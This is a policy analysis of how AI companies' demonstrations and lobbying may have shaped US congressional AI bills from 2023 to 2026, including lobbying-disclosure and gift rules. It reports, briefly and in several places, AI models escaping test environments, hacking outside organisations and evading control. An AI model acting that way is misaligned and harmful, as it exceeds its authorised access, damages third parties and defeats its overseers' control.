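### House Democrats question Anthropic

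On 30 July, the day after Altman's meetings, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Twenty-two House Democrats wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 10 August, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The group included Ro Khanna and Delia Ramirez, who had missed the Mythos demonstration in May.

Their letter describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that tested its models, left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. The earliest break-in happened in April, before the committee watched Mythos, but the members wrote that Anthropic had apparently not noticed any of the break-ins for months. A promise to tell legislators everything would not have helped in May, because Anthropic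 was apparently still unaware of them.

The letter contains 17 numbered questions, with a two-week deadline. The members asked for the logs from the tests, the instructions and scoring the models received, and the number of times in the past year that a model inside Anthropic had left its authorised environment.

Their most searching question was whether Anthropic had checked its explanation of the incidents in any other way than by reading the models' written reasoning. The company had classed the incidents as operational failures because the models believed that the internet was simulated, and its published evidence for that belief seemed to be this reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. Their question shows that members of Congress could ask hard technical questions when they had a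 written account to study.

They also called for public hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. In early September, Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the letter, joined Senator Bernie Sanders to announce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which was much more drastic than what either company wanted.

### Little progress in September

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

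Meanwhile, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September, industry leaders signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these voluntary measures with the lack of progress on binding ones. Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than calling for regulation, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

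Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. This was probably the bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. In October, Hashim and Irwin judged that those talks were a long way from a deal.

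### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly offering lawmakers a complete draft of an AI safety law. Politico obtained the confidential text and spoke to three people who knew about the effort, but did not say which lawmakers had received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it was a legal version of proposals the company had publicly advocated since June.

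A finished bill is the most direct form of legislative subsidy, since a member who agreed with Anthropic could have introduced it with little work. The bill also shows what the company wanted much more precisely than the Mythos demonstration did. A legislator could have learned from the demonstration that AI could break into a bank, but not that Anthropic wanted a judge to decide whether the government could stop such a model.

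Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk above the threshold would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, which would have prevented a repeat of June's phone calls and 90-minute deadline.

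Anthropic's draft closely resembles the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Both set the threshold at about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and both rely on private evaluators and override state laws on the same three subjects. Both may have borrowed from California's AI laws, so the resemblance doesn't establish that Anthropic wrote or copied the House bill. Politico noted that Anthropic's wording mirrors those laws, including SB 53, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53 among the laws closely related to her bill.

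The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic wanted the government to convince a judge first. Anthropic's version would better protect companies from rushed or political decisions, and Anthropic had just experienced one that it considered unjustified. But it would also delay a suspension, and a model that has escaped its developer's control can do a lot of damage in that time.

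TechCrunch questioned whether the draft addressed the right danger, because people in the industry were worried about agents hacking other companies, and those agents had caused harm far below the draft's threshold. It also doubted that evaluators could be independent of developers who paid them. The draft forbids payments that depend on an evaluation's results, but evaluators may still hope to be rehired. If a critical report cut the chance of renewing a $10 million annual contract from 90% to 50%, it would cost the evaluator an expected $4 million, even if the company paid this year's fee in full.

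Anthropic's position on state laws was also awkward. It had backed several, and its head of state and local government relations had said the company hoped states would keep passing stronger ones. But its federal draft would have overridden some of them. A company can consistently support state laws until Congress passes a national one, though states could then not pass stronger laws if the national one proved weak.

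### The proposals in December

Another bill that autumn, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Because the request was public, anyone could compare it with the bill.

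By early December, three more ambitious proposals led the debate. In November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that added a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

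*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Only MONITOR requires approval before release. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

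The table sets the companies' requests beside these bills and the two from July.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Threshold for blocking a model | Who evaluates and who pays | Liability and penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's requests, June and July | Opposed | None reported | Commerce Department, with more public money | None reported | One national standard, or matching state laws |
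| Anthropic's draft, October | No | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; a judge decides | Registered private evaluators, whom developers may pay | None reported | Overrides some |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | No | Risk of catastrophic harm; Homeland Security decides | Companies report incidents themselves | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | None reported |
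| FRONTIER Act, July | No | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; commerce secretary decides | Licensed private verifiers, whom the largest developers hire | Fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | Government can block dangerous models | New Commerce regulator sets up evaluations | None reported | Keeps stronger ones |
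| SAFE AI Act, draft | No | "Serious and immediate danger" | Government evaluators inside companies | Fines, and liability for unintended actions against third parties | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Model stays unreleased until approved | New Commerce regulator sets up evaluations | None reported | Keeps stronger ones |

The July bills were closer to what the companies wanted than the December bills were. Both companies wanted a national standard, and the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws, as Anthropic wanted. By December, the leading proposals no longer included that provision, and one contained the approval rule that Altman had opposed in June.

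The sponsors' reasons also had little to do with what companies had shown Congress. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer, who had occasionally spoken with Altman in 2023, cited recent incidents and experts' warnings.

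Schiff's case is less clear. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September, he wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". He called a proposal for truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising. The companies may have helped convince him that the danger was serious, but his bill includes a licensing system, so he did not adopt OpenAI's preferred remedy.

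Supporters of private evaluation think government will never keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, endorsed the July FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI moves faster than any law and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world results, would adapt better than fixed rules. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but developers might also choose the least demanding verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that with only about five frontier developers, government evaluations might be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

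The same institute thought liability would make the other obligations effective. Fines for missing paperwork do not compensate a company that someone else's agent has hacked. SAFE AI's liability rule would have applied directly to the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered, without anyone having to show that 50 people might die. It would also give developers a financial reason to prevent accidents that no evaluator had thought to test for. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given how quickly these models improve.

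None of the three proposals had become law by early December, and all will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The White House's AI task force moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The companies will therefore choose and pay their own auditors before Congress has decided whether they should.

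## Did the demonstrations set the regulatory agenda?

AI companies have been showing their products to members of Congress since 2021, and by late 2026 several members were proposing serious laws on AI. The conclusion that the demonstrations set the agenda combines four claims: that they gave companies access to lawmakers, changed what lawmakers believed, changed which remedies lawmakers considered, and changed the law. Each claim needs its own evidence, because sixty members can have dinner with a chief executive without changing their opinions, and a member who does change their mind may never write a bill.

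### Access

OpenAI and Anthropic had extensive access to legislators. This is the easiest claim to check, because it depends only on whether meetings took place. By June 2023, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, and in 2026 both companies met regularly with committees and senators.

It is much less clear that the demonstrations gave developers their access to legislators. Good evidence would be a member who came to see a product but would have turned down an ordinary meeting, and nobody has identified one. By the time of the 2023 dinner, Altman ran the company behind the most talked-about product in the country, and many of the guests would probably have come to hear him talk even without a demonstration.

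The best experiment on access to Congress concerns campaign donations. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices on behalf of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them "active political donors", and the rest called them "concerned constituents".

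Offices that knew they would be meeting donors were no more likely to grant any meeting (52%, compared with 57% of the others), but they sent more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended at 12.5% of these offices (about eight of 64), compared with 2.4% of the others (about three of 127).

Because the offices that learned about the donations were chosen at random, shared politics cannot explain the difference. But when Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states for *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, they found no evidence that donors had greater access. The results are compatible, since answering a records request takes much less of an official's time and attention than a meeting.

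Neither experiment involved a product, but researchers could adapt Kalla and Broockman's design by inviting some offices to a live demonstration and others to a briefing without one. Nobody seems to have tried this, so although there is strong evidence that developers had exceptional access, the evidence that demonstrations gave it to them is still weak.

Only nine representatives signed on to the chemical bill during Kalla and Broockman's study, at the same rate whether or not their offices knew about the donations. Kalla and Broockman considered nine too few to show whether contributions affect legislation.

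### Beliefs

The only evidence on whether the demonstrations changed members' beliefs is a few remarks from people who chose to talk. To find out, a researcher would have to question members before and after a demonstration, and ask the same questions of similar members who did not attend.

Most of these legislators held their views before the demonstrations. Ted Lieu wanted an AI agency months before he hosted Altman, and Andrew Garbarino wanted the government to use AI for defence before the Mythos session in May. The demonstrations may have made them surer or given them an example to share with colleagues. But no member is on record as reversing a position because of a demonstration, so the evidence that the demonstrations set the agenda is weak.

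There is better evidence about what gets legislators' attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and others only described the think tank. The researchers then tracked whether recipients clicked on the material.

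Stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Arguments about economic competition worked as well as arguments about ethical harm, regardless of the legislator's party.

A demonstration supplies both a fact and a story. Garbarino's account of Mythos emptying bank accounts is a very good story with few of the facts an expert would want, and the experiment suggests that the missing facts may not have weakened its effect much. But clicking on a link takes a second and need not change anyone's mind. The sender was also a think tank with nothing to sell, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had used such a product.

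### Remedies under consideration

The third claim would be well supported if a lawmaker had taken up a remedy soon after a demonstration, in the form the company proposed, without having favoured it before or heard it elsewhere. The 2023 licensing proposal comes closest. But Altman made it at a public hearing where another witness had already called for an agency, and nobody has reported that he raised it at the dinner the night before.

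*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant research. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way the industry influences policy, for example by steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. In 13, they named advocacy, which included private meetings and "salon dinners". In nine, they named "information management", and one of the paper's examples of this is a presentation to a policymaker that covers a technology's benefits but leaves out its risks.

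These numbers measure what informed people believed, not how often companies succeeded. The interviewer showed people a list of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most, and people are more likely to mention "agenda-setting" when they see it on a list. Only two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, and four of the 17 interviews were with people at European or British organisations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. All the interviews took place two years before Mythos.

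Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees also described pressures unrelated to any product, such as elected officials' feeling that refusing to meet a lobbyist is a snub. One said the biggest channel of influence was "industry consensus", because governments often defer to it.

More recent research has not filled the gap. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how AI policy becomes partisan, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It does not test whether meeting a company changes what a legislator proposes.

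An effect on Congress would be hard to detect even in a very good study. Suppose the organisers of the 2023 dinner had drawn the 60 guests by lot, and that 5% of members would have introduced an AI bill anyway. Three guests would be expected to introduce one if the dinner had no effect, and six if it doubled the rate. But even with no effect, there would be about an 8% chance of six or more guests doing so, so a researcher could not be confident that the dinner had made a difference. In reality the guests chose to come, and members already interested in AI are more likely both to accept such an invitation and to write a bill.

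The clearest sign in 2026 that a company may have shaped the remedies under discussion was Anthropic's draft bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain risks. The draft bill included both ideas, and Anthropic told Politico that it had been advocating the underlying proposals to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny.

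The Senate version does not fully match Anthropic's proposal. It would let companies challenge a decision in court, as is normal for federal regulation, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to persuade a judge first. If Anthropic did influence the senators, it probably did so through meetings about its written proposals. There is moderate evidence that developers helped shape the options Congress discussed, but only weak evidence that demonstrations did.

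### The law

Congress has passed no law regulating frontier developers, but the demonstrations could still have influenced policy by preventing one. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

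But Congress's failure to act is weak evidence that anyone stopped it. Suppose Congress had a 5% chance of passing a strong AI law in a given term without the demonstrations and a 1% chance with them. That would be a large effect, but Congress would still pass no such law 95% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so its inaction barely helps distinguish the two. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* notes that Congress had already stalled on privacy and social media, without demonstrations of unreleased models. There is no good evidence that demonstrations changed federal law.

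### An Anthropic researcher resigns

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the company. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. The Associated Press covered the resignation the next day in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

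Coxon's warning described what his colleagues believed, without demonstrating anything, and some of them quickly confirmed it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon had also given up his equity in Anthropic, so his warning was hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

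Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their planned ban on superintelligence, and Lieu promoted his kill switch bill.

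Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the warning drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, including from lawmakers who seldom said much about AI. This is unusually good evidence of an effect on attention, because these lawmakers spoke about the warning itself, under their own names and within days.

One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee because it would save staff the work of learning about AI.

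The table compares the resignation with the two best-documented closed demonstrations.

| | House dinner, May 2023 | Mythos session, May 2026 | Coxon's resignation, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | About 60 House members | Members of one House committee | More than 100 million views online |
| Public reaction from members | Two guests commented by name | The chair described a Mythos demonstration weeks later | Dozens called for action within three days |
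| Proposals afterwards | Senate licensing framework in September, with no known link to the dinner | Calls for agencies to get access to such models, much as the chair had wanted before | A bill to ban superintelligence, a select committee, and renewed interest in existing bills |
| New federal law | None | None | None |

The comparison is unfair to the closed demonstrations in one respect, because their effects are less likely to appear in news reports. People respond publicly to a public event, but a member who changed their mind in a closed session might only tell an aide. If a company did persuade members, that should eventually show in bills and in how sponsors explain them, but in 2026 the sponsors mostly talked about incidents.

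Coxon did more to draw attention than to shape remedies. The kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act dated from July. The News International credits the resignation with getting Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune onto the same legislation, but Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". At most, Coxon's warning sped up their work.

The most visible warning Congress had received about AI sped up legislation only briefly. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, considered the chance of action before the November elections essentially gone. On 29 September, 19 days after the first report, Cruz and Klobuchar told the same reporters that the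 talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The politics had hardly changed. The House had only four working days left before the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had co-hosted Altman's dinner in 2023, did not want Congress to "smother American innovation", and Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules anyway. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also noted both Trump's opposition and the lack of consensus in Congress.

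### Other reasons for Congress's interest

ChatGPT's popularity is the obvious alternative explanation for members' interest in AI in 2023. It made them curious about AI, made them want to meet Altman, and gave OpenAI a reason to send him. If it caused both the interest and the demonstrations, the two would have increased together even if the demonstrations had no effect. Lieu's January 2023 resolution fits this explanation, since he wrote it with ChatGPT months before he invited Altman to dinner.

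The incidents of 2026 are the best-supported explanation for that year's bills. Lieu introduced his kill switch bill two days after OpenAI's models escaped, and he cited the escape. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used similar reasoning to demand a vote on their own bill, which would set up a federal programme to assess AI systems. In a letter quoted by Solender, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

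The incidents also partly explain the reaction to Coxon, because members were responding to several events at once. Four days before he resigned, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. In the days afterwards, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and leaders of several large AI companies called for slowing development, which sent AI shares down around the world.

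Independent demonstrations explain the regulatory agenda no better than company ones do. House leaders had brought in professors before Altman's dinner, and terrorism researchers at NCITE showed members models without safeguards three weeks before the Mythos session. In June, Garbarino used an example from the NCITE session as readily as the one about the bank. The NCITE researchers had no model to sell, and their demonstration had evidently stayed with him too, so it is hard to credit Anthropic alone with his sense of urgency.

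Voters probably matter more than either. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond both to people in their states, especially politically engaged supporters of a party, and to national politicians. The study covers state lawmakers' agendas in general, not Congress. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political strategy, made a similar claim about politicians in general when he explained to Axios why the company was promoting its policies in the states. He said that politicians claim to lead, but typically "they follow where the voters are". His view gives some reason to doubt that a law would originate at a dinner. The AI bill that Johnson planned to bring to the floor that September was a narrow one about data centres, which had already provoked a public backlash.

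The effect of campaign money is harder to assess. Chalfant (2026) reported in *AI titans influencing regulation* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were moving into political spending, and that Leading the Future, a fund that backs AI-friendly candidates, had supported five House Democrats in one week in April. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that such spending could get a company's allies meetings with senior people, but it cannot easily explain why members of both parties spent the summer writing rules for the same companies.

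### The case for influence

The argument that the companies influenced the regulatory agenda is strongest if it does not depend on any single demonstration. At the Senate hearing in 2023, senators mostly asked about more immediate problems such as jobs and privacy, while Altman also wanted models tested for the ability to escape control or help someone create a biological agent. Three years later, the leading federal bills concentrated on catastrophes of this kind. Anthropic's draft covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. On this view, the companies shaped which dangers Congress worried about, partly through their demonstrations.

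Congress's lack of expertise makes it plausible that the demonstrations set the regulatory agenda. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Chalfant that governments "often don't know what questions to ask", and argued that they should involve the industry for this reason. But this is also why the industry can have so much influence, since people who don't know what to ask tend to adopt the questions of whoever explains the subject to them. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, gave a small sign of this when he told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated".

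Mythos provides the most striking example of a change of mind, though in the executive branch. The Trump administration had mocked warnings about AI and ended its predecessor's testing requirements in its first week. By spring 2026, it was discussing government review of models before release. Platformer, whose author discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, attributes the change to Mythos. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120.

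However, the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so officials did not need a demonstration to take it seriously. A user that can run a model as often as it likes learns far more about it than people watching a demonstration. The episode is good evidence that a model's abilities can change policy, but much weaker evidence that demonstrating the model to legislators does.

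Another serious explanation for Congress's fears, besides the companies' influence, is that the dangers turned out to be real. In 2023 a senator had to take it on trust that a model might escape its developer's control, but by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Academics such as Stuart Russell, who had no product to promote, had also been giving similar warnings. The incidents would probably have drawn Congress's attention to these risks even if Altman had never visited.

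### The case against influence

Developers disagreed with one another, so Congress could not have followed them all. IBM opposed licensing when Altman supported it. In 2026 Altman wanted the government to test models but not have the power to hold them back, while Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to suspend a model if a judge agreed. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with Leading the Future, told Chalfant that writing rules without the people who build AI was a "dangerous fantasy," but consulting them would have given Congress several incompatible sets of rules.

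OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over details, but both wanted a single national standard, so preemption of state laws is the best test of their joint influence. So far they have mostly failed to get it. In 2025, less than two months after Altman told Cruz that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against Cruz's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The bills of summer 2026 revived the idea, but the three leading proposals in December left stronger state laws in place.

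The companies also seem to have had little influence on the one approval rule among those proposals. Hashim and colleagues describe Adam Schiff's licensing bill as in effect formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. Altman had called for licensing in 2023, but he had been arguing against approval requirements for more than a year by the time a senator introduced a full licensing regime.

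Because Congress tends to pass nothing, its members' support also commits them to little, and they can call for urgent action without having to vote on it. Axios points out that companies can similarly propose sweeping policies knowing that they will probably not be enacted, and can still claim later to have warned Washington. In September many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by December the party was turning to the subject. Companies will have many more chances to show members of the new Congress what their models can do.

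## Disclosure rules and independent checks

Suppose a frontier developer with registered lobbyists hosts a private dinner for 40 House members in mid-May. The chief executive and two engineers demonstrate an unreleased model, and a member asks whether Congress should license such models. No American law requires anyone to announce the dinner, keep a transcript or publish what the model did. An outsider would have to look for evidence of the dinner in filings that Congress designed to track lobbying, gifts and share trading.

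### What counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to report on their "lobbying contacts" and the work behind them. The U.S. House Clerk's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a contact as any oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about the subjects listed in the Act. Covered officials include all members of Congress and the staff of members and committees.

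Running the model for the guests isn't necessarily a lobbying contact, because the communication has to concern something like legislation, regulations or federal policy. The chief executive's answer about licensing would be a lobbying contact. Preparing the demonstration would then also count as lobbying activity if the company meant it to support that kind of conversation.

Calling the evening educational would probably not keep it from counting as lobbying. In one of the guidance's examples, a lobbyist phones the member she used to work for and asks only about the status of a bill. Her client presumably expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member, so the routine question does not by itself exempt the call.

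The Act exempts testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information. It also exempts communications that a company could not report without illegally disclosing secrets. This last exemption might cover parts of the classified sessions that OpenAI and Anthropic held for committee staff in April 2026.

A company with its own lobbyists has to register only if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who works 65 days in a quarter could spend 12 of them lobbying Congress without counting as one.

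OpenAI appears to have reported no spending in these filings for January to September 2023, when its campaign was at its height. That period included both the GPT-4 breakfast and the House dinner. Ithildin, an anonymous website that compiles public records, lists OpenAI's spending for the last quarter of that year as $260,000, and PowerMap (2026), another little-known site, lists the same figure for the whole year. Reporting nothing for the first nine months may have been legal, depending on how much time Altman and his small policy team spent on lobbying.

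### What a quarterly report contains

Anthropic was already registered to lobby when it demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 May 2026. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists bills and general subjects, the House, the Senate, the White House, two government departments and seven lobbyists. It does not mention Mythos, the demonstration, the committee or any member of Congress. The form has fields for the chambers and agencies a company lobbied, but not for whom it met or when.

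Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra, who reportedly led the session, are not among the seven lobbyists listed. The form covers only people who acted as lobbyists, and a researcher who gives an occasional briefing may not qualify, so their absence is not a sign of concealment.

The word "cybersecurity" is the closest the report comes to mentioning Mythos. Anthropic listed "Reliability, Cybersecurity, Infrastructure and National Security" among its subjects, and the equivalent line a quarter earlier did not include "cybersecurity". Someone who already knew about Mythos could guess why it was added. Anthropic signed the report on 20 July, 68 days after the demonstration.

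The report gives more detail about Anthropic's other interests. It names several bills on chips and export controls, and lists military procurement, "supply chain risk" and acceptable use, the subjects of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was therefore lobbying on that dispute in the same quarter as the demonstration. But the form lists the chambers and agencies contacted by broad subject area, so Anthropic may have raised the dispute only with the White House. The form also doesn't require a company to state whether it supports or opposes a bill.

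OpenAI's computer industry entry for the last quarter of 2025, on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), is even vaguer. Its single line covers AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright.

Companies must disclose their lobbyists' earlier government jobs, so outsiders can look them up. Legilist, which republishes the filings, lists Jared Powell as a former chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Benjamin Merkel was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

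The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate publish the reports and refer false or incorrect ones to the US attorney in Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. They cannot enforce the law themselves. Even an accurate report from Anthropic could contain no information about the demonstration.

### Who pays for the dinner

The House and Senate have similar gift rules. A member may generally accept a meal worth less than $50, and less than $100 in gifts a year from the same source, but this allowance does not cover gifts from lobbyists or companies that employ them. The developer in the hypothetical case therefore could not use this allowance to buy everyone dinner.

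An AI company could pay for the food at a "widely attended event", but the organisers would have to expect at least 25 people from outside Congress and invite a range of people from an industry or with an interest in the subject, so a members-only dinner doesn't qualify. The company could also serve snacks that do not amount to a meal, ask members to pay for themselves, or speak at someone else's event. House guidance lets universities, foundations and similar nonprofits that do no advocacy provide meals at educational events, so a think tank of this kind can host a meal more easily than a company can.

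OpenAI apparently had no registered lobbyists in May 2023. If so, the gift rule would have let it give each of the House members a meal worth less than $50. The reporters who described the menu did not mention who paid for the meal.

These rules restrict what members may accept, but the public seldom learns about a meal they allow. The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026) requires registered companies and their lobbyists to file half-yearly reports on contributions and "certain payments for event costs", and a record of a meal is most likely to appear there. Those costs include payments for events that honour a member or that a member holds. If two members hosted the dinner and the developer paid for it, the report should give the date and the amount. If the developer held an educational dinner in its own name, it might not have to report the cost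 there.

### Trading on what a member saw

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider trading law applies to members of Congress and their staff, and bars them from using nonpublic information from their jobs for private profit. A member who watched an unreleased model break into a computer network could therefore break the law by selling shares in a security company the next morning. The information would have to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Watching ChatGPT in May 2023 gave members little nonpublic information, because anyone could use it.

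Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in May 2026, but many of their investors, suppliers and competitors did. OpenAI filed to go public that June, according to the Revolving Door Project, so members may eventually be able to use what they learn about a model to trade its developer's shares.

Members must report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, giving the value as a range. An outsider could see that a member sold the security company's shares in May, but not that the member had been at the dinner. Even knowing about a briefing may not be enough to show that a member traded on it. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had received briefings on the coronavirus when he sold shares worth between about $630,000 and $1.7 million in February 2020, roughly a week before markets fell. He said he had relied on public news reports, and the Justice Department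 closed its investigation without charges.

For the hypothetical dinner, the filings would probably show that the developer lobbied the House on AI that quarter and how much it spent in total. They might also show that a guest traded shares. They might well not disclose the dinner, and they would not describe what the model did.

### Lobbying expenditure

OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending about $500,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. They spent more than $3 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

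| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | About $2.99 million | $3.13 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1 million | $1.56 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

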